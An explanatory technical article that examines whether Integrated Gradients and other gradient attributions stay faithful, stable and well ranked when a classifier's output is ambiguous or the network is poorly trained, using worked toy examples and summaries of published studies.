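# How Reliable Are Integrated Gradients and Other Gradient Attributions When a Model Is Uncertain or Poorly Trained?

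## What gradient attributions measure, and what it means to trust one

A feature attribution method tries to explain a single output of a machine-learning model. It takes the model and one input, and gives each input feature a score meant to show how much that feature contributed to the output. The features can be pixels, words or the fields of a loan application. A developer might use the scores to find out why a model made a mistake, and a doctor might use them to check that a diagnosis rests on medical evidence.

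Gradient-based methods compute the scores from derivatives. The software used to train a neural network already computes how the output changes with the weights. It can also compute how the output changes with the input, so the scores take little compute. The simplest gradient-based methods are the input gradient and input times gradient. Integrated Gradients (IG), which three Google researchers published in 2017, builds on both. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews this family of methods at length.

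### Three ways to score one email

A spam filter with two features shows how the methods differ. Let $x_1$ be the number of links in an email and $x_2$ the number of exclamation marks, and suppose the trained filter computes

$$z = 2x_1 + x_2 - 3, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logit $z$ is the score a classifier gives a class before it turns scores into probabilities, and $p$ is the probability of spam. An email with three links and one exclamation mark has a logit of 4 and a spam probability of 0.982. An empty email has a logit of −3 and a spam probability of 0.047.

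The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each feature. The gradient of the logit is (2, 1) for every email. The gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times (2, 1), or about (0.035, 0.018) for the three-link email. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient of the class probability to explain a classifier's decision in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. A small increase in a feature raises the prediction if that feature's entry is positive and lowers it if the entry is negative, by an amount roughly proportional to the entry's size.

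Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. On the logit, that gives 6 for the links and 1 for the exclamation mark. These add up to 7, the difference between the empty email's logit of −3 and this email's 4. For a linear model, this is the same as multiplying each coefficient by its feature value, and the scores account for the whole change in output. On the probability, the scores are 0.106 and 0.018, which add up to only 0.124, while the probability rises by 0.935.

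The shortfall comes from saturation. At a logit of 4 the probability curve has almost stopped climbing, so the derivative there is tiny, however much the links contributed to the logit. Large networks saturate too. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, written by the inventors of IG, describes an image classifier that gave a photograph of a fireboat a score of 0.999961 for the correct label. Input times gradient, summed over the whole picture, came to 0.000046, and the map highlighted pixels below a bridge with no visible connection to fireboats. Dimming the photograph step by step towards black showed that the score was flat over most of the brightness range and rose only below about a fifth of full brightness.

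In the spam filter, saturation shrinks both scores by the same factor, so their order is preserved. This depends on the filter's linearity and isn't guaranteed in general. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-feature network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the entire output. If we add a minor second feature to get $f(x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$, then at the input (2, 1) the gradient and input times gradient are both (0, 0.1). Both methods rank the minor feature above the one responsible for most of the output, even though nothing about this function is uncertain or badly trained.

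### How Integrated Gradients is built

The remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* was to look at gradients along the whole climb. The method needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image or the empty email. The attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

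$F$ is the output being explained, $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point where the gradient is computed moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average partial derivative along that line, and the factor in front is feature $i$'s value in the input minus its value in the baseline. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps.

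For the three-link email, the average slope of the probability curve along the line is 0.935 / 7, or 0.134. The links get 3 × 2 × 0.134, about 0.80, and the exclamation mark gets about 0.13, which sum to 0.935 before rounding. On the saturated function, IG ranks the inputs correctly, giving $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.1.

The adding up is no accident. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method for the formal properties, or axioms, that it satisfies:

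- Completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Sensitivity has two halves. If input and baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. If the function does not depend on a feature at all, the feature gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function for every possible input get the same attributions, whatever their internal wiring.

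The input gradient fails the first half of sensitivity, as the saturated function shows. Two other methods of the time, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, use their own rules to pass scores back through the network, and they fail implementation invariance. Many paths lead from the baseline to the input, and each gives an attribution that satisfies completeness, but Sundararajan and colleagues proved that only the straight path always gives equal scores to features that have equal values and interchangeable roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) identifies the straight-path formula with the Aumann–Shapley rule, which economists already knew as a way to split a shared cost.

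The axioms hold for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, including one with random weights, so satisfying them doesn't show that a model is accurate. If the spam filter had learned meaningless patterns, IG would still divide the filter's output exactly among the features. Completeness fixes only the total, and the division among features depends on the function, the baseline and the path. IG also only partly solves saturation. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that the flat stretches of the path still contribute disproportionately to the scores.

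### Four kinds of unreliable output

People who distrust an attribution because "the model was unsure" or "the model was bad" can mean at least four situations.

A model's output is ambiguous when two or more classes have nearly equal probability. For example, the spam filter gives an email with one link and one exclamation mark a logit of exactly 0, which is a spam probability of 0.5. If half of all such emails are spam, a perfect filter would also give 0.5.

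A model can also be confidently wrong. A newsletter with three links and an exclamation mark also scores 0.982, and nothing in the score shows that this is an error. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog post shows IG maps for several photographs that the image classifier mislabeled. In two of them, the maps highlighted blurry shapes resembling a walking stick and a vacuum cleaner, the labels the network had wrongly chosen. The post treats these maps as clues to the error and suggests feeding the pictures back as negative examples.

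A network may also have failed to learn its task, because it was never trained, its training stopped early, or its labels were bad. An untrained classifier with the usual small starting weights spreads its probability fairly evenly over the classes, so its outputs are often ambiguous too. This is probably one reason why people confuse poor training with ambiguous outputs. A network can have the first without the second, since one trained on shuffled labels can end up very confident.

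Finally, a network that is accurate everywhere else can fail on an input unlike anything in its training data. Baehrens and colleagues saw a mild case in a two-dimensional toy problem. Near the edges of the plot, far from the positive class, some of their gradient vectors wrongly pointed away from that class instead of towards it. These vectors were also extremely short, so a reader who checked length as well as direction would have had some warning.

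*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of uncertainty that statisticians call aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from classes that overlap in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. You can't tell from a probability of 0.5 alone which kind produced it. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models, or run one model several times with random parts switched off, and measure how much the predictions vary. If every prediction is 0.5, the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero, even though the output is as ambiguous as it can be.

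### Three things "reliable" can mean

Researchers judge attributions by at least three standards. Faithfulness is how well the attribution matches what the model actually uses. Annotation agreement, also called plausibility, coherence or localization, is how much the attribution overlaps with what a human expert marks as relevant. Stability is how little the attribution changes when the input changes slightly or the model is retrained with another random seed. There are good reasons to keep these standards separate, and *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) does so by scoring its methods individually on faithfulness, coherence with human explanations and continuity.

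Some X-ray images carry a timestamp, and *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) explains how to make a cancer-detection network depend on it. If the labels are corrupted so that medical features alone cannot give high accuracy, any network that still scores well must be using the timestamp. A faithful attribution map of that network highlights the timestamp. Its agreement with a radiologist's annotation of the tumour would be close to zero, even though the map correctly shows that the network relies on the wrong feature.

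Sundararajan and colleagues found milder versions of this in real models. In a network that classifies questions by answer type, IG gave weight to the word "charles" as evidence of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. The network could not distinguish those atoms because its architecture did not fully combine the atom features with the atom-pair features, so the identical scores were not the failure of IG that they appeared to be.

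The opposite case, a map that looks right but misrepresents the model, is more dangerous because people have less reason to check it. Wang and colleagues describe a classifier that calls a husky a wolf because there is snow in the background. Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, two older gradient-style methods, partly reconstruct the input picture, so they can highlight the dog even though the snow caused the error. The map would match a box that a human drew around the animal, but it would hide the role of the snow. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge relies on it. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-provided labels, since incorrect predictions need explaining as much as correct ones.

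Stability is also distinct from the other two. A method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable but worthless. An unstable attribution can also be correct. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0). At the input (1, 1.01), the first feature is the smaller one all along the path, so IG gives it the whole score. At (1.01, 1), the second feature gets the whole score. Changing each feature by 0.01 reverses the ranking, yet both rankings describe the function correctly. Retraining can have a similar effect on real networks. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two models can assign identical labels yet have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because two networks that agree on labels can still assign different probabilities.

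Measurements of stability depend on the yardstick. Zhu and colleagues use a local Lipschitz ratio,

$$L(x) = \max_{\tilde{x}\ \text{near}\ x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x}) \rVert}{\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores at $x$. It is the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the input, so a high value means an unstable attribution. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, instead rank the features by absolute score before and after a disturbance of the input and compute the correlation between the two rankings, at least for tabular data. The spam filter shows how far apart these can be. Its probability gradient is about fourteen times longer at $p = 0.5$ than at $p = 0.982$, a large change in the scores, but links outrank exclamation marks at both.

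Even faithfulness, the standard that matters most for debugging, has no single test. Two popular tests use the features an explanation ranks highest. Comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted probability falls when those features are deleted, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those features are kept. For example, suppose a filter flags any email that contains either of two words, and an email contains both. An explanation that names only one of the words passes the sufficiency test, because that word alone is enough to flag the email. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because the email is still flagged when that word is deleted. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A report that attributions are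 "less faithful" under some condition is therefore incomplete without the name of the test used.

In a controlled setting where a network could take a shortcut, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that better behaviour didn't always come with more plausible explanations, and that the network didn't always use the shortcut less when its explanations looked more plausible.

### The claim and its parts

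The claim at issue is that gradient attributions, including IG, become random and rank features wrongly when a network's output is ambiguous or the network is poorly trained. This sounds reasonable, and published papers make claims similar to parts of it.

Mikriukov and colleagues hypothesize that explanations are inherently unstable and unfaithful where epistemic uncertainty is high. They tested IG along with other methods and report a strong negative correlation between that uncertainty and stability. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge, which is different from a near-tie between classes. Zhu and colleagues would withhold explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high, because an explanation describes the model, and a model is of little interest where it has seen no data. This argument is about relevance and would hold even if the scores described the model correctly.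 Their experiments also used SHAP, a method from cooperative game theory, instead of gradients. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns more mildly that explaining a highly uncertain prediction may lend it false confidence. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) states that gradients "shatter toward white noise as depth grows". The causes it gives are depth and training objectives that leave input gradients unregulated, and an accurate, confident network can have both.

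With the weights, baseline and number of steps fixed, IG returns the same scores for the same input every time, so the scores are not literally "random". The word could still mean that the scores are unrelated to anything the network learned, or that they change erratically with small changes to the input or with the training seed. A test has to specify which meaning it is checking.

An attribution method can only rank features wrongly if there is a right ranking, and sometimes there isn't one. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), IG gives all the attribution to the first feature, while the Shapley–Shubik rule, which averages over the orders in which features could be added, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either "somewhat subjective". Disagreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is wrong. A ranking can be wrong because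 it doesn't match how the network actually depends on its features, or because it doesn't match an expert's markings. When a network is poorly trained, a ranking will often match the network's dependence on its features but not the expert's markings.

That leaves several separate questions, each with its own kind of evidence:

1. Does ambiguity alone do damage? The comparison has to hold the network fixed, and set its attributions on near-tied inputs against those on clear-cut ones. A deletion test, which removes features in order of attribution to see how soon the output changes, can then check the rankings.
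2. Does poor training alone do damage, and to what? A randomization test compares a trained network's attributions with those of a copy whose weights are random. If the copy's scores look like noise, they may still be a faithful picture of a function that is itself close to noise.
3. How much do rankings move between networks that are equally accurate and differ only in their training seed? If they move a lot, instability is not special to bad models.
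4. How much of a wrong ranking comes from the baseline, the path or the numerical sum? These can mislead on any network.
5. Does the converse hold, so that a confident and accurate network earns trust for its attributions? For the plain input gradient the fireboat is already a counterexample: the label was correct, the score was 0.999961, and the map pointed under the bridge.

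## What an ambiguous output does to gradients and rankings

A classifier with several logits turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, then

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \log p_c = z_c - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiating the logarithm with respect to the input, and then multiplying by $p_c$, gives

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Big).$$

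A feature therefore raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit by more than its probability-weighted average effect on all the classes' logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the same formula, and *ECSEL* (2026) has a version for proportional changes in a feature.

### Two classes

With two classes, $p_2 = 1 - p_1$, and the formula shrinks to

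$$\nabla p_1 = p_1(1-p_1)\,\nabla(z_1 - z_2).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, about 0.01 at 0.99, and 0.00004 at the fireboat's score of 0.999961. So the gradient of the probability is largest when the output is ambiguous, and it vanishes as the model becomes certain.

Noise can swamp a gradient more easily when the model is certain than when it is uncertain. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make this point about the training loss in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The loss for a correct class is $-\log p$. When the model is highly confident in that class, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so a little noise left over from training can dominate the gradient.

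As in the spam filter, the factor scales every feature's derivative equally. A two-class model's input gradient therefore gives the same feature ranking for the probability and the logit difference, at any level of confidence.

IG can rank features differently on the logit and on the probability, because it adds up gradients from many points and the factor differs from point to point. If the logit is linear, its slopes are the same at every point and the order stays the same. If it isn't, IG on the probability gives most weight to the part of the path where the output is ambiguous. Suppose that on the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), feature $a$ raises the logit from 0 to 4 during the first half, and feature $b$ raises it from 4 to 10 during the second half. IG on the logit gives $a$ a score of 4 and $b$ a score of 6. IG on the probability gives $a$ 0.482 and $b$ 0.018, since the probability had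 already reached 0.982 when $b$ began to act. Both rankings are correct for their respective outputs, and they differ even though the final probability is above 0.999.

### Three or more classes

When there are more classes, it helps to separate the class one is explaining from its rivals:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_{s\neq c}\alpha_s \nabla z_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_c}.$$

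The weights $\alpha_s$ add up to one, and the strongest rival has the largest. Here the ranking can depend on which classes are competing.

Two inputs can have the same probability for a class but different top-ranked features, because the gradient also depends on which other classes are likely. Suppose a program sorts email into spam, personal mail and newsletters. Each extra link raises the spam logit by 2 relative to personal mail, but by only 0.5 relative to newsletters, which also contain links. Each exclamation mark raises it by 0.5 relative to personal mail and by 2 relative to newsletters. If an email's probabilities are 0.50 for spam, 0.45 for personal mail and 0.05 for newsletters, the gradient of the spam probability is 0.46 for links and 0.16 for exclamation marks. If a second email has the personal mail and newsletter probabilities swapped, the two scores swap too. Both rankings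 are correct, because the first mostly reflects what separates spam from personal mail, and the second what separates it from newsletters.

A method that explains only one class's logit misses this. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, give an example from a bird classifier that assigned a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.221 for albatross and 0.731 for northern fulmar. They used Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late network layer by their gradients. The maps for the two logits both highlighted the bird, since both logits depend on there being a bird. When Wang and Wang blurred the pixels that the albatross map had marked as counting against albatross, the albatross probability fell to 0.013, when it should have risen. When they instead computed the map from the softmax probability and repeated the blurring, the albatross probability rose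 to 0.835.

The same happened across the bird dataset, on images where the runner-up class had a probability above 0.1. Between the top two classes, the runner-up's share of the probability averaged 0.290 at first. Keeping only the features that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the runner-up raised this to 0.406 with maps of the logit and to 0.776 with maps of the probability. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment, and the share rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with logit maps and 0.759 with probability maps. Their heatmaps didn't look like the originals, and they had to correct an equation in a different experiment, but the main result held. Someone who explained single logits in cases like these could easily conclude that ambiguous predictions have meaningless attributions, when much of the trouble would come from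 explaining the wrong output.

### Why a single logit can mislead

Srinivas and Fleuret's main argument goes further. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to every logit:

$$\tilde z_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x).$$

Adding $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax by the same factor $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The original and modified networks therefore give the same probabilities for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$, where $g$ can be any differentiable function.

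A two-class network with logits $z_1 = 2a$ and $z_2 = 2b$ shows how this affects IG. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), IG on the first logit gives $a$ a score of 2 and $b$ a score of 0. Adding $5b$ to both logits changes the scores to 2 and 5, so $b$ now ranks first, even though the model's class probabilities are the same for every input. IG's implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the first logit is now a different function. The difference $z_1 - z_2$ is $2a - 2b$ in both networks, so its attributions don't change, and neither do those of the probability.

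Lerma and Lucas note that if a feature raises all logits by the same amount, it has no effect on any probability. Two such features can still have very different logit gradients. Algebraically, two training runs could rank them in opposite orders, but Lerma and Lucas don't show this happening in a real network.

In practice, the logit gradients of ordinary image classifiers tend to highlight relevant-looking structure, which is puzzling if they could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier's logits also define an implicit model of what each class's inputs look like, with $e^{z_c(x)}$ as an unnormalised density. The logit gradient then points towards more typical members of the class, and looks sensible if the implicit model happens to resemble the real data.

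They tested this with four networks on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A standard network reached an accuracy of 78.0%. A network also trained to match the data's density, with a technique called score-matching, reached 72.2%, one pushed away from that density reached 74.9%, and one with a penalty on large gradients reached 76.6%. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy the network kept. The score-matched network and the one with the gradient penalty kept the most, and the network pushed away from the data's density kept the least.

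To check whether the first two networks simply coped better with missing pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret used all four sets of gradients to choose which pixels to remove for the standard network. The gradients of the score-matched and penalised networks identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. So the least accurate of the four networks had some of the most useful gradients, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient quality just follows accuracy. They leave open why ordinary training should produce a sensible implicit density.

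Their advice is to avoid logit gradients. Practice is split, often by accident. Wang and Wang note that IG was proposed for probabilities, but popular tools apply it to logits because PyTorch classifiers usually omit the softmax layer. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities for IG, since its path already deals with vanishing gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found that its IG variant scored worse on logits than on probabilities in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. In contrast, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests whether attributions find a trigger planted in the input, recommends logits for gradient and path methods because they locate features better, though it found that the gap shrinks as the number of classes grows. *Procedural Fairness via Group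 Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) also uses the logit, to avoid saturation, but its model has a single logit and a sigmoid, so that logit already works as a difference between two classes.

The log-odds of a class, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, has most of the advantages of both the logit and the probability as a target. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) explains a class's logit minus a summary of the other classes' logits. This difference equals the log-odds when the summary is the log-sum-exp, $\log\sum_{s\neq c} e^{z_s}$, which is one of the options in the paper. Adding $g$ to every logit doesn't change the log-odds, and its gradient ranks the features exactly as the gradient of the probability does. Its gradient also lacks the factor $p(1-p)$, which shrinks the probability's gradient when the model is confident.

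### Conflicting evidence and absent evidence

A model can reach a probability of 0.5 in different ways. *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (2023) describes two, using terms from earlier work on choosing which examples to label. An input has conflicting evidence when it strongly supports more than one class, and insufficient evidence when it gives little support to any. *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* calls these dissonance and vacuity, and splits a classifier's predicted entropy into the two.

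Attributions differ between the two cases. Two invented models illustrate this, each with one logit, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1).

The first model has the logit $2a - 2b$. The logit is 0 and the probability is 0.5 at (1, 1), at the baseline, and everywhere on the straight path between them, so the gradient of the probability is always 0.25 × (2, −2). IG gives $a$ a score of +0.5 and $b$ a score of −0.5. The scores sum to zero, as completeness requires when the output equals the baseline output. They also describe the model faithfully, since setting $a$ to zero lowers the probability to 0.12 and setting $b$ to zero raises it to 0.88. But if a user ranks features by absolute score, the two tie, and the smallest error in the weights will break the tie one way or the other. The ranking is arbitrary because it ignores the sign, not because the output is noisy.

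The second model has the logit $0.04a + 0.02b$, which comes to 0.06, a probability of 0.515. IG gives $a$ 0.010 and $b$ 0.005. This is again correct for the model as it stands, with $a$ contributing twice as much as $b$. But suppose that 0.04 and 0.02 are the weights that unlimited data would produce, and that training on a finite sample leaves an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each. The gap between the weights is 0.02, and the error in the gap has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.071$. The chance that the trained model has the two features in the wrong order is

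$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.02}{0.071}\right) \approx 0.39,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin toss would give 0.5. With weights ten times larger and the same errors, the chance is 0.2%.

| Logit | Probability at (1, 1) | IG scores for $a$ and $b$ | Chance of reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2a - 2b$ | 0.500 | +0.500, −0.500 | practically 0 (with signs) |
| $0.04a + 0.02b$ | 0.515 | 0.010, 0.005 | 39% |
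| $0.4a + 0.2b$ | 0.646 | 0.097, 0.049 | 0.2% |
| $3.04a + 3.02b$ | 0.998 | 0.250, 0.248 | 39% |

These are illustrations, and the errors in a real network's weights are neither independent nor all the same size. In the last two rows, the ranking is almost always right at a probability of 0.646, which is far from certain, but at 0.998 it is wrong as often as at 0.515, because the two weights are again only 0.02 apart. The ranking's reliability depends on how large the gap between two features' contributions is relative to the error in them. A model with little evidence for anything will tend to have small gaps, which seems to account for most of the truth in the claim about ambiguous outputs.

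Even a reversed ranking would be faithful to the network that produced it. If the trained weights were 0.01 and 0.05, $b$ would matter more to that network. The failure is that the ranking is unstable between training runs, which no one can see from a single network's attribution map.

The total that IG distributes also depends on the baseline. Both models above give the baseline a probability of 0.5, so an ambiguous output leaves IG little or nothing in total to distribute. The spam filter gave its baseline, the empty email, a probability of 0.047, and gave an email with one link and one exclamation mark exactly 0.5. This output is as ambiguous as the others but has plenty of evidence behind it, and IG distributes 0.453, with about 0.30 going to the link and 0.15 to the exclamation mark.

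### Near the decision boundary

A related worry is that attributions change abruptly where the model switches from one class to another. Write $d$ for the logit difference of a two-class model. The rate at which the probability's gradient changes is

$$\nabla^2 p = p(1-p)\Big[\nabla^2 d + (1-2p)\,\nabla d\,\nabla d^{\top}\Big].$$

The second term comes from the softmax and is zero at $p = 0.5$. Its effect is largest at probabilities of about 0.21 and 0.79, but even there it changes only the gradient's length and not its direction. Any rapid change in the ranking must therefore come from $\nabla^2 d$, the curvature of the logit difference. A straight boundary does not cause such changes, however ambiguous the inputs near it. Ambiguity magnifies the effect of curvature on the scores, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$.

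Real decision boundaries are often far from straight. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi et al., 2024) gives the example of two patients with similar cholesterol levels, similar sodium intakes and the same diagnosis. The model's boundary winds between and around them, so a different feature ranks first by gradient for each. With a smoother boundary, the same feature would rank first for both.

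Hill and colleagues turn this into an uncertainty estimate for explanations. They treat a feature's attribution as an unknown function of the input, observed at a number of sample points. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the function's value at other inputs, and use the variance of each prediction as the uncertainty estimate.

The fit depends on a kernel, a rule for how much the explanation at one input should reveal about the explanation at another. An ordinary kernel uses the straight-line distance between inputs. Hill and colleagues instead sample points $m$ on the decision boundary, where the model's probability is 0.5, and measure the distance between them along the boundary:

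$$k(m, m') = \exp\big[-\lambda\, d_{\text{geo}}(m, m')\big].$$

To compare two inputs that lie off the boundary, they average this quantity over boundary points, giving more weight to those close to each input. If the boundary between two patients winds, the distance along it is long, the kernel value is low, and one patient's explanation has little weight in predicting the other's. They prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces always lowers the similarity. Explanation methods that sample randomly add a second source of variance, which is zero for a deterministic method such as IG.

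In a synthetic test, the decision boundary oscillated sharply in the middle and flattened out towards the sides. Every point on the boundary is equally ambiguous by definition, but the estimated uncertainty was highest in the middle. Hill and colleagues also simplified real models in steps to check whether the estimate fell. It went from 2.67 to 1.75 to 0.25 on a credit dataset, and from 0.236 to 0.157 to 0.078 on handwritten digits. For a larger image classifier it barely moved, from 0.029 to 0.028. By default they explained the models with a version of SHAP, so this isn't direct evidence about IG. The tests also show that the estimate follows the model's complexity, but not that the explanations it flags are wrong. Sampling the boundary is slow, and the method only handles classification.

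*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports wider attribution intervals at smaller class margins in random forests, but *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) also found unstable rankings among confident predictions.

### Attributing the uncertainty itself

When a prediction is ambiguous, a user may care less about which features support the predicted class than about which ones make the model unsure. Users can look for those features by applying an attribution method to a measure of the model's uncertainty instead of the class score.

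Entropy is an obvious candidate for the quantity to attribute when a model is uncertain. For two classes with logit $d$, its gradient is $-d\,p(1-p)\,\nabla d$. This is zero at $p = 0.5$, where entropy is largest, so the plain input gradient can't show which features made the model unsure. IG can do better with a suitable baseline. In the model with logit $2a - 2b$, a baseline of (0, 0) gives both features zero at (1, 1), because entropy is at its maximum along the whole path. With a baseline of (1, 0), where the probability is 0.88, entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.69 on the way to (1, 1). IG attributes the whole increase to $b$, the feature that introduced the conflict.

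Much of the work on entropy uses Shapley values instead of gradients. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) extends this work to models with several interdependent outputs, and notes that the choice of quantity, such as entropy or the width of a prediction interval, determines which aspect of the uncertainty is explained. Some networks predict their own error variance, and IG can be applied directly to that output. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) did this for a network that corrects gyroscope readings. The same gyroscope axis had the highest attribution for both the correction and its predicted variance, so a feature that makes a model uncertain can also be the one it relies on most.

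Another approach measures how much attributions vary by running the network many times with random parts switched off, computing IG for each run, and taking the variance of each feature's score. Completeness justifies this, because the scores in every run add up to the change in output from the baseline. The variance of that change therefore equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of the scores. Researchers usually report only the variances, which leaves out the covariances between features.

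In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) evaluated this approach on a wine-quality dataset with 11 features and on handwritten digits. They switched off either neurons (dropout) or single weights (dropconnect) and combined each with several attribution methods.

On the wine data, the researchers first repeated the procedure with new random seeds. With dropout, the rankings from IG had an average correlation of 0.97 between repeats, compared with 0.005 for sampled Shapley values and 0.13 for LIME, which both rely on sampling. The researchers then raised one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its mean, which ought to make it a bigger source of uncertainty. The feature usually moved up the IG ranking but tended to move down the rankings from the two sampling methods.

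The results on the digits were less clear. IG was again almost perfectly repeatable, but when Schiller and colleagues inverted patches of the image, those patches moved down the uncertainty ranking under every method. They suspect that the test may be poorly suited to images. They also ran a version of the deletion test, replacing the features with the highest uncertainty attributions and tracking the model's uncertainty, but the results on the digits were inconsistent. They see a basic problem with this test, because an image with parts replaced may be unlike anything in the training data, so removing a source of uncertainty can create a new one. Two metrics meant to measure whether a method attributes uncertainty to the right features were almost uncorrelated on both datasets.

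## Gradients of untrained and badly trained networks

Ambiguity concerns a network's output, while poor training concerns its weights, and the input gradient is a product of weights. Take a network with $L$ layers of ReLU neurons, weight matrices $W_1$ to $W_L$ and a final weight vector $w$. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla f(x) = W_1^\top D_1\, W_2^\top D_2 \cdots W_L^\top D_L\, w .$$

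Each $D_l$ is an activation mask, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron in layer $l$ that is on for this input and a 0 for the rest. Before training, the weights are random with a mean of zero, so the gradient is a product of random matrices, and the input affects it only by switching neurons on and off.

If we multiply out the matrices, each pixel's derivative becomes a sum over paths from that pixel to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are on, and zero otherwise.

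### Noise at initialisation

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, used this sum to work out how similar an untrained network's gradients are at two different inputs. The weight products of two different paths are uncorrelated, so any similarity has to come from paths that are on for both inputs. They assumed that half the neurons in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as if each neuron tossed a coin. With $N$ neurons per layer, about $(N/2)^L$ paths are on for one input and $(N/4)^L$ for both, so the correlation between the two gradients is

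$$\frac{(N/4)^L}{(N/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

Ten layers leave a correlation of about 0.001.

"The Shattered Gradients Problem" plots the derivative of small untrained networks that take a single number as input, at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembles a random walk, so neighbouring points have similar values. With 24 layers, it resembles white noise, even though neighbouring points are only about 0.016 apart.

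Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay. In residual networks, which have these connections, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$ for $L$ layers if the network also uses batch normalization, a standard rescaling of the neurons' activity. For a 100-layer residual network, the theory predicts a typical correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's own contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

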